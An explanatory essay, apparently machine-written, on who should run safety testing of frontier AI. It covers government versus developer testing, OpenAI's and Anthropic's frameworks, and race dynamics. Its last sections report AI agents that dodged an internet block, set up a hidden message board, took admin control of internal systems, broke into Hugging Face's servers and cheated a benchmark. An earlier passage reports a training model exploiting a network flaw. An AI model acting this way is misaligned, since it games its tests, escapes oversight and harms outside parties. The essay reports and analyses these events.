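# Whether governments or developers should be the main testers of frontier AI safety

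## Who tests frontier AI and why it is disputed

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, such as the newest versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The developer, which is the company that trains the model, also decides whether to release it. Before deciding, the developer runs safety evaluations, which test what dangerous things the model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. Most safety testing of frontier models is self-evaluation, in which the developer designs the tests, runs them and judges the results.

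The dispute over this arrangement starts from a conflict of interest. A developer that finds a serious danger in its own model faces delay and extra cost while its rivals carry on. Some critics want a public tester, meaning a government body that tests models itself. Others would give the work to outside assessors, which are private organisations separate from the developer. Still others would leave the tests with the developer but have somebody else audit its claims or practices against a stated standard.

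### Tests and access

A capability test measures what a model can do. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) describes a demanding kind in which specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons work with the model over a long period and look for abilities that would help someone build or use such a weapon. A benchmark is a cheaper capability test, made up of a fixed set of tasks, often multiple-choice questions, that a computer can give the model and score within hours.

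In a safeguard test, the tester takes a model that its developer has trained to refuse certain requests and tries to get round the refusal, for instance by tricking the model into writing instructions for a cyberattack. A model can show a dangerous ability in a capability test, such as attacking a computer network, and still pass a safeguard test by reliably refusing to help. Developers often rely on safeguards when they release capable models, so an error in either kind of test can put a dangerous product on the market.

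How much a tester can find out also depends on access. With black-box access, the tester sends requests and reads the answers, much as a customer does. White-box access lets the tester study the model's internal workings and, on a broad definition, question the developer's staff and read its records. Grey-box access falls between the two. Benchmarks need only black-box access. Stein and colleagues classify the harder adversarial tests, in which testers build extra tools around a model or analyse its internals, as needing grey-box or white-box access. The developer has white-box access from the start, while anyone else has only the access that the developer grants or the law requires.

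### Sunak's case against self-evaluation

Rishi Sunak's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) is the clearest early statement of the dispute. Sunak, then the British prime minister, gave the speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, a week before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He noted that the only people then testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. He said that even they did not always fully understand what their models could become capable of, and that they had some incentive to compete to build the best models quickest. The country should therefore not rely on them "marking their own homework". He argued that the state should do this work because only governments can properly judge dangers to national security and only states have the "power and legitimacy" to protect their citizens.

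After making this argument, Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something people did not yet fully understand. Instead, the government would build up its own ability to test models. It had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and Sunak now announced an AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its access to models would depend on the goodwill of the companies, which Sunak said had "already trusted the UK with privileged access". At the close of the summit a week later, he announced that like-minded governments and AI companies had agreed to work together on testing new models before release. According to City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*, he said no one else could replace a sovereign government's responsibility and knowledge in this work.

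These are four separate arguments, and they do not all lead to the same tester.

The argument that developers should not mark their own homework is about bias. Anyone who relies on it has to show that a developer's stake affects which tests it chooses, how hard it pushes the model, where it sets the pass mark, or what it publishes. Even proof of such bias would only support using an independent tester, which could be a university or a private laboratory. Sunak's remark that developers do not fully understand their own models is about ignorance, and it counts at least as heavily against a newcomer to the subject as against the people who built the model.

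Bias in self-evaluation does not by itself prove that governments test better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer with white-box access finds nine out of ten dangerous abilities in its model and conceals three, so the public hears of six. An honest outsider who can only send queries finds five and reports them all. The public learns more from the biased developer in this case, but if the developer conceals five, it reports only four and the public learns more from the outsider. The comparison thus depends on how large the bias is and how much the outsider misses through weaker access, fewer staff or less time, and a critic of self-evaluation needs evidence on both. Even when the outsider reports fewer abilities, readers have better grounds to believe its report, because they cannot tell how much the developer has held back.

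The argument from competition also assumes that rivalry shortens or weakens the tests and that the public tester is not itself competing. The second assumption is less obvious than Sunak made it sound, because governments compete over AI too. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) cites the stated American policy of achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and officials who answer to a government with that aim have their own reason to approve a model too readily. A public tester may also be rushed if it has to finish by the developer's launch date.

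The national security argument holds only if a proper judgement requires knowledge that governments have and cannot share. This is plausible for some risks. Judging how much a model would help a hostile state or a terrorist group requires knowing what they can already do without it, and much of that knowledge is secret. But the argument covers only some of the risks Sunak wanted his institute to examine, which ranged from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. Secret intelligence adds little to a test for bias, for example. It also matters more for judging results than for running the tests, and governments can give security clearances to people outside government. The word "only" in Sunak's sentence is therefore much stronger than the need for secrecy justifies.

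A state can compel a company to grant access, delay a product or ban it, and its ministers answer to voters. This power and legitimacy concern who should make decisions, and would justify government testing only if whoever makes the decisions must also run the tests. Medicine manufacturers run clinical trials and regulators decide based on the results, so the two roles can be separated. Sunak's plan also made no use of the state's power to compel, because it gave the government a laboratory but left developers free to refuse it access.

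Several academics replied on the same day in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). The philosopher Carissa Véliz shared the distrust of developers and took it further. She said that technology executives' conflicts of interest are too deep for them to advise governments on regulation, and that the history of car safety shows that no industry can regulate itself. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected to waiting to regulate. He pointed out that data-protection and anti-discrimination laws set out what society expected well before today's AI existed, and said that a government that holds back lets the companies determine what it can regulate. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer, wanted researchers to investigate data on dangerous behaviour by driverless taxis independently of the companies, and regulation only if the companies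 would not share the data. None of the three proposed that officials run the tests.

### Lessons from nine regulated industries

Other industries settled long ago who checks dangerous products, and they did so in different ways. Stein and colleagues, four researchers at Oxford and one at the Hertie School, compared nine oversight regimes. Eight are American: civil aircraft certification, medical software approval, radio device authorisation, audits of companies' annual reports, monitoring of credit ratings for securities, and cybersecurity checks at nuclear plants, on the power grid and at defence contractors. The ninth is the European Union's regime for large online platforms.

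They use "audit" broadly enough to include safety evaluations, and they divide any audit into three steps: developing the method and rules, collecting the evidence, and judging it. For a benchmark, developing means choosing or writing questions that fit the risk being tested. Collecting means running the model through them, which can take considerable engineering work. Judging means deciding what the scores imply, whether more tests are needed, and what the developer has to correct. A single test can therefore have up to three testers, one for each step. For example, a company might run a test that officials designed, and a private laboratory might judge the outcome.

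For each step there are four kinds of tester to choose from. Stein and colleagues drew their typical strengths and weaknesses from the literature on auditing:

| Kind of tester | Independence | Resources | Competence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Works under public scrutiny | Inflexible | Grows if the public cares about the risk | Security clearances and legal mandates |
| Private auditor whom a public body appoints | Needs to do good work to win the next appointment | Inflexible, because of tendering | Specialist | Depends on security clearance |
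| Private auditor whom the developer selects | Has reason to be lenient to win the next contract | Flexible | Specialist | Depends on security clearance |
| The developer's own staff | Serve private interests | Directly available | Know the product in detail | Full internal access |

These are idealised types, and real testers can fall short of them. Stein and colleagues note that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for example because they also sell consulting services. The table also shows why the dispute is hard to settle on principle alone, since the most independent testers have the least flexible resources and the party with the easiest access has the most to gain.

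The paper's main finding is that public bodies do more of the auditing work where "criticality" is high. Criticality combines how much harm the product can do to third parties, how uncertain the risks are, how sensitive the information is that an auditor must see, and how costly it is to verify that a firm has kept the rules. In aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies take a large part in every step. For radio devices, where the potential harm is small and there are many devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks the auditors. Public bodies also tend to be more involved in concentrated markets, where even a slow-moving body can keep up because it has only a few firms to examine.

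Based on this pattern, the authors recommend that public bodies take a direct part in AI tests that bear on critical risks such as national security, require grey-box or white-box access, and involve sensitive information. They suggest that the testing team might include officials, experts chosen by the public body, and senior people from the developer. A private market under public oversight could handle checks on a company's governance and security, as well as simpler black-box tests such as benchmarks. This would divide the work by type of test, with no single main tester.

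Their measurements are rough. They rated each industry low, medium or high, scored as 1, 2 and 3, on these factors and a few others, such as market concentration and the rarity of the skills involved. They estimated uncertainty from the length of international technical standards and the share still in draft, and harm from ratings in a national risk register. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66, aviation 2.43, and accounting and radio devices 1.43 each. AI's score ranged from 1.7 to 2.86 because so much about its risks was unsettled. That range runs from near accounting to above nuclear cybersecurity, so a reader who doubts that AI is very dangerous can accept the whole analysis and still reject public testing. The paper also attributes the light public role in testing radio devices partly to less sensitive information, yet its appendix rates that sensitivity as high.

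Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of full-time auditors in a public body if criticality and market concentration stay high. They divided the number of officials doing comparable work in other industries by each industry's revenue, then multiplied by $25 billion, their figure for the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024. Aviation has about 1,820 such officials for $63 billion of revenue, or 29 per billion, which gives roughly 720 for AI, stated as a range of 600 to 900. The same method gives 100 to 200 based on medical devices and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity, though the last range scales up a group of fewer than 40 people. They call these figures a first, simplistic estimate and concede that the number of audits an industry requires need not track its size. A few developers could multiply their revenue without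 releasing many more models.

They also estimated the staff needed for each kind of test. Running a set of automated benchmarks on one new model would take one to three people for a week. Within one to three years, if the risks prove high, a red-teaming exercise, in which experts attack the model and search it for dangerous abilities, would take ten to a hundred people for a month. Most of the staff time would therefore go to the tests that they want public bodies to join.

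The study describes who audits in nine industries but does not measure how well they do it, which is a more serious limit than its arithmetic. Following a theory of governance from institutional economics, Stein and colleagues assume that an arrangement works when the auditor's characteristics match the conditions of the industry. They acknowledge that they establish no causal link. Regulators may have taken charge of checking aircraft because public checking is safer, because a disaster made it politically necessary, or because a government department already employed the engineers.

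### Positions in 2025 and 2026

The American government's approach has shifted. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order against state-level regulation of AI. By May 2026, according to *New York Times* reports recounted by Hatheway, the administration was weighing another order to set up a working group of officials and executives, who would find ways to vet new models before release. Under one option, the National Security Agency, the national cyber director's office and the director of national intelligence would oversee the review. The review would not necessarily have allowed the government to block a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, was already testing models under voluntary agreements with developers.

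By the end of September, President Donald Trump had sided with the industry. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes an agreement between Trump and technology executives under which AI companies police themselves. In place of new federal rules, the executives accepted voluntary measures, including stricter internal controls and third-party safety assessments. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports that venture capitalists and founders at a technology gathering in San Francisco were delighted with the hands-off approach. Because the agreement includes outside assessors, its supporters are no longer defending self-evaluation alone, but they reject mandatory requirements.

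Some developers want stricter safeguards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for them and promised to slow the development of the most advanced models after a series of security breaches in 2026. In one of these breaches, OpenAI's own AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face.

Hatheway trusts neither the companies nor the White House. She argues that a review without consequences is not oversight, and that a working group the companies help to design is not independent of them. She adds that independence is hard to achieve because private companies own nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70 percent of new doctoral graduates in AI go straight into the private sector. The academics who remain depend on corporate partners for computing power, which affects the questions they ask. If she is right, a government that wants to test frontier models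 has to hire from a small pool and compete with the salaries of the companies it is examining. She would model a better system on how the United States regulates new drugs. That comparison supports a narrower government role than public testing, because drug companies conduct the trials themselves under rules the regulator sets. In Stein and colleagues' terms, the developer collects the evidence, and the state controls the rules and the judgement.

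Outside assessors are a possible compromise between governments and developers, but they are also disputed. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a grave danger. This complaint is the reverse of the one against developers, since an assessor already convinced that AI is dangerous may also have a stake in the result, even if no money is involved. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems. That problem affects every possible tester, because changing who runs a weak test does not by itself improve it.

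### What the public prefers

In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, most respondents preferred a government review of the most advanced AI models to relying mostly on companies' own tests. *AI Toplines* (2026) reports the answers of 1,007 likely American voters, surveyed online on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The question began by explaining that some officials warn that too much regulation could create red tape and slow innovation, while others suggest that the most advanced models may need a review like the one for new drugs. Respondents then chose between two approaches. Under "light-touch oversight", the government "would rely mostly on companies to test their own AI models" and would intervene mainly after something had gone wrong. Under "safety review", the government "would create a formal review process for the most advanced AI models" before their wide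 release. Sixty-eight percent chose safety review, 20 percent chose light-touch oversight, and 12 percent were not sure. Majorities of Democrats (76 percent), Republicans (64 percent) and independents (63 percent) chose safety review.

TIME describes the institute as a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. The question's wording also combines who does the testing with whether the government acts before or after something goes wrong, so a respondent who cared only about the timing would have had to pick the review. The review option did not specify who would run the tests. Another question in the same poll dealt more closely with who would test. Respondents were given an argument for and an argument against federal work with AI companies to let government experts test the most advanced models for national-security risks before release. Fifty-nine percent supported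 it and 23 percent opposed it.

Neither question offered the option of a tester outside government and industry. A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, included that option when it asked who should test AI systems for safety before release. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72 percent named independent experts, 48 percent the government and 37 percent each company. The shares total well over 100 percent, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. The government's share was closer to the companies' than to the independent experts'.

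## Developers' own safety rules under competition

Developers write most of the rules for deciding when a frontier model is too dangerous to release. They publish these rules in safety frameworks, which specify when test results require particular safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also specify who chooses the tests, who judges the results and who makes the final decision.

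### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area OpenAI sets a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical when it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. In cybersecurity, for example, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. It also requires them during the development of a Critical model, and promises to halt development until it has specified which safeguards are needed.

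OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every model the framework covers. Its own team writes the tests or adopts them from elsewhere, and for each test OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group weighs the scores with other evidence, including how reliable the tests were. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, an attack on the model by experts, or a test by an outside assessor. It then assesses the planned safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

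OpenAI uses outside assessors only if it decides that a release warrants them and finds their help available and feasible. It promises to publish the scope of its testing, its results in each area and its reasons for major releases, but it may redact or summarise them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, in the newsletter ailabwatch, called this version clearly better than the one before but underspecified. It said that OpenAI rarely states how sure it must be that a safeguard works, which leaves little to hold the company to. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

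### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, relies on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release may go ahead. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. Approval by the board and the trust is required only if the decision to proceed rests largely on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks.

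Anthropic's policy defines the role of outsiders more clearly than OpenAI's does. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a report covers a model that passes its threshold for automating AI research and the published version omits information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic's officers or governing bodies decide whether these conditions hold, though the trust can demand a review at other times. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential details. At least 200 employees must see the unredacted report, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. These provisions make it harder to hide a bad result, but the policy gives no reviewer or employee the power to stop a release.

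Both companies thus control all three of Stein and colleagues' audit steps, and their top executives can overrule the specialists who did the work.

### How interest can bias an honest test

A developer can report accurate numbers and still mislead the public and itself, for example through its choice of test. In November 2026 Business Standard described research in which Anthropic criticised tests that count how often a model refuses harmful requests. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores well on such a test, although a person in distress may need a kind answer that points to help. Single-question tests also miss models that refuse at first but comply after several follow-up questions. A developer with a launch date has reason to keep using the easy test as long as its model passes. Developers also use AI models to grade other models' answers, and Anthropic warned that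 these graders can favour models from their own company.

Results also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into drawing out what a model can do. A tester can let the model reason step by step before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting), or have it try a task many times and keep the best attempt (best-of-N). Without such help, a dangerous model can look harmless. In its policy history, Anthropic (2026) records that it admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked these basic techniques. The company judged that these evaluations were unlikely to have understated the model's abilities by much. Nothing in the admission suggests that the lapse was deliberate, but outsiders learned of it only because Anthropic chose to tell them. Even a well-meaning team may check a reassuring score for mistakes less carefully than an alarming one.

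The choice of which results to report can matter even more. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of passing any one noisy test by luck, and its developer runs five independent tests and reports only the best result. The model will fail all five about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵), so the developer will have a pass to report 67 percent of the time. With ten tests, the figure is 89 percent. Real tests tend to share weaknesses, so their results are less independent and the developer gains less by picking among them.

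The more tests a developer can choose from when publishing a result, the less readers learn from a pass, even if the result is accurate. Suppose that a safe model passes each test 80 percent of the time and a dangerous one 20 percent. If the test is agreed on in advance, a safe model is four times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. If the developer runs five tests and reports the best result, a safe model will almost always have a pass to report, but a dangerous one will too about two-thirds of the time. The safe model is then only about one and a half times as likely to be reported as passing.

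The usual remedy for selective reporting is to name the tests and pass marks beforehand and then publish every result. Medicine learned this from drug companies that published their favourable trials and withheld others. OpenAI's advance scores are a partial version of this remedy. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far from the danger threshold. It reasoned that the best tests change too quickly for the board to approve them ahead of time and that fixed tests may miss new risks. Those are good reasons, but a developer that can freely choose its evidence can more easily choose what suits it, so readers need some other reason to trust the selection.

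### Why each developer rushes

Competition makes these temptations stronger. Suppose two developers can each test their next model fully or rush. The invented numbers below show what each developer gains, with the row developer's gain first.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests fully** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **Developer rushes** | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

If its rival tests fully, a developer gets a payoff of 5 by testing and 7 by rushing ahead to take the market. If its rival rushes, the developer gets 2 by testing and 3 by rushing. Rushing pays more in either case, and because the rival faces the same choice, both rush and get 3. Each would get 5 if both tested, but neither can bring that about alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a developer that sincerely wants full testing faces the same payoffs as one that does not care.

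Legal liability can change the outcome. If a developer expects to pay more than 2 in damages for rushing, testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. With expected damages of 1.5, rushing against a careful rival still yields 5.5, so one of the two will rush while the other tests. Expected damages depend on the chance that harm occurs, that somebody traces it to the developer, and that a court awards damages. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth above safety. If such suits succeed, they will raise the expected damages for rushing. Liability cannot fully deter a developer from risking a disaster whose cost exceeds everything the developer owns.

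Reputation works in a similar way. If customers and job candidates reward the careful developer with a gain of more than 2, rushing is no longer the better choice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that this already happens and calls it a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. Reputation also rewards care only if outsiders can tell which developers have been careful. A developer that runs five tests and publishes only the best result can earn the same reputation as one that publishes all five.

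The two developers might also restrain each other because they compete again with every new model. Each could test fully until the other rushes, and then rush in every later round. A developer that rushes first would then gain an extra 2 once and lose 2 in each round that follows. Neither has a reason to rush first if both value each round at least half as much as the one before it, but this again depends on each seeing what the other does.

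A common rule with a penalty above 2 gets both developers to 5 directly. This explains why a company may ask for regulation but decline to follow the same standard alone. The rule needs an enforcer outside the race, but the enforcer doesn't have to run the tests.

All of this assumes a payoff of 7 for rushing alone, and how much a developer would actually gain is an empirical question. If a rushed model is likely to embarrass its maker or cause an accident, the payoff may be only 4, in which case a developer does best to test if its rival tests. Both would still rush if each expected the other to, but a credible promise to test would be enough to reassure them.

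### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the work, so a team's speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the AI causes no disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. The variable *e* measures the enmity between teams, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

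If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, the model has an equilibrium in which each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*ne*), up to a limit of 1. In an equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), each team chooses 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Adding a third team lowers each team's safety level to one third and raises the risk to 67 percent. If the two original teams were half as hostile, both would choose full safety. A larger μ also raises safety, because skill then decides the race more often and corner-cutting less often.

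The most surprising result is that disaster can be more likely when every team knows every other team's skill. The leader then takes only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows, and almost none if the runner-up is close behind. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*. With two fully hostile teams and μ = 1, the lead averages one third, so the risk of disaster is 67 percent, compared with 50 percent when the teams know nothing about skill levels.

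This complicates the case for publishing test results, because scores that show rivals how close the race is could make it more dangerous, whoever runs the tests. However, the model assumes a single race with one winner, in which teams cannot observe each other's precautions or make a binding agreement about them. It shows how competition can reduce safety but does not measure how much it has done so at real companies.

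### Signs that competition weakens the rules

Both frameworks contain provisions that depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 version lets the company adjust its safeguard requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards, but they also tie its minimum to that of the least careful competitor.

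Anthropic went further in February 2026. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were well short of the danger thresholds or the required safeguards were in place, regardless of what other developers did. Under the current policy, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a significant lead in building a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Otherwise it may pause, as a clarification in April confirmed, but it has not promised to.

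Anthropic explains the change with the race argument. If one developer stopped while others carried on, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation had not yet arisen. The critic Nathan Calvin, in a list reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, counts the change among Anthropic's failings because the company abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own. One can defend the change as honest, since a promise the company expected to break would have protected nobody. Either way, a developer has given competition as its reason for weakening a safety rule, which is very direct evidence for the race argument. But this evidence concerns what the company promises, and a developer can weaken its promises and still test its models just as rigorously.

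In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and the outside groups it invited days for safety checks that had earlier taken months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. The framework it published the same month does emphasize automated tests that can keep up with more frequent releases, with occasional deeper studies to check them. Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, so the shorter time alone does little to show that the testing got worse. But OpenAI needed faster tests because it chose to release models faster.

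The Future of Life Institute published an external comparison of AI companies, the AI Safety Index, in July 2026. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" because all four had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds.

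The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies whose models anybody can download and adapt. The grades also rest mainly on public documents, plus a survey that only five of the nine companies completed. They therefore favour companies that publish a lot, and they cannot measure how well any company tested. The finding on pause commitments is more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new texts. Four rivals weakened their commitments in similar ways, which fits the race argument, but they may also have copied each other or learned that their early promises were too rigid.

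### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is the best evidence on the other side. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model called Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 18 August it disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent.

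On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first Critical model. OpenAI then released the model with stronger safeguards. Its own tests had produced the most unwelcome result its framework provides for, and it published that result and accepted extra burdens. We would not expect this if developers always found what they wanted to find.

A second pause came within weeks, after a model in training exploited a faulty network setting on 20 September to gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Later that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised.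 This is a stronger case than either pause in training, because the company gave up a planned product because of its own tests.

OpenAI held back one model but continued to sell others from the same generation. Its newsroom page, *Safety*, lists a safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, on 5 November. The page also names GPT-6.1 Sol among the company's latest models. Stopping the model that failed and passing the rest may be exactly what a working safety process does. It also means that the company's restraint cost it less than ending a product line would have.

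According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without an incident prompting it. It used the time to move staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei, who argues for slowing down, recommended that everyone wait 60 to 90 days, but the wait his company adopted on its own is less than a quarter of that minimum.

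There are two reasons not to put too much weight on these examples. First, OpenAI's pauses came at a time of close public scrutiny, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI said the incident was not the only reason for its new measures, but appearing careless would have harmed the company much more than in an ordinary year. Second, the public hears only about the pauses that companies announce and cannot count the times when a worrying result led to no delay.

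OpenAI's account of its September pause fits the game above rather well. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI also called for common standards so that companies that take longer to test and secure their systems do not lose out to faster rivals. Developers can evidently accept such a disadvantage for some weeks, but nobody has yet shown that one would accept it for a year while its competitors caught up.

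### The developers' case for testing in-house

A good argument for testing by developers is that they know the model best and can test it throughout training. They can find a weakness while it is still easy to correct, then test again after the correction. A tester who arrives shortly before launch can find the same weakness only when the product is almost finished. Developers can also make versions of a model for testing. OpenAI, for instance, tests its models' capabilities on versions that almost never refuse a request, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Since any single round of testing may miss something, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do and reassesses its tests when better techniques appear.

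The events of 2026 strengthen this case, because much of the danger arose before any release. OpenAI's models escaped their limits during evaluation and training, while the company alone was running them. Even honest pre-release testing by an outsider would have come too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Somebody would have to gather the evidence for it during the run, and the developer's staff are the obvious people to do so.

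However, outsiders can also judge a model's safety if developers share what they know about it. In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside assessors access to unfinished models, source code, training data and its researchers, which would let them learn much of what insiders know. In its own policy, Anthropic favours outside judgement in the long run, writing that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and determine whose safety arguments are adequate.

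## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

While OpenAI was testing its own models' hacking ability, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task on its own with tools such as a web browser. The agents' tasks did not call for an attack on any real company. OpenAI's staff had seen agents getting around their restrictions more than six weeks before the break-in.

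### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI describes the earlier events in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 8 May an agent in training received a task it could not complete because the material was on the internet, which OpenAI had blocked it from accessing. It spent a long time looking for a way round the block. By 13 May other agents were leaving notes for one another in a shared internal system, which became an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet use at around that time, but the agents kept using the board through June.

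On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and saw that the agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal system, and after a second alert, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, added protections and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day, and according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), nobody noticed.

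OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and says the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board. The company thus had full access to its own systems and had collected the evidence, but misjudged what it meant. Either commercial pressure or an ordinary mistake could explain why the staff let the run continue on 27 June, and OpenAI has published nothing that would let an outsider tell which.

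### The breach and its discovery

Between 11 and 13 July the agents got into Hugging Face by using login details that its users had left exposed online and exploiting flaws in its systems. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An unreleased research model powered about 95 percent of the agents, and the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards on both models for the test.

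METR found that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken into in the prescribed way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for another way to get a passing score, and they targeted Hugging Face to find clues about how the test was scored. A flaw in the benchmark therefore contributed to the attack, and an outside tester using the same benchmark would have encountered the same flaw. AISI has also reported unsanctioned actions by agents in its cyber tests.

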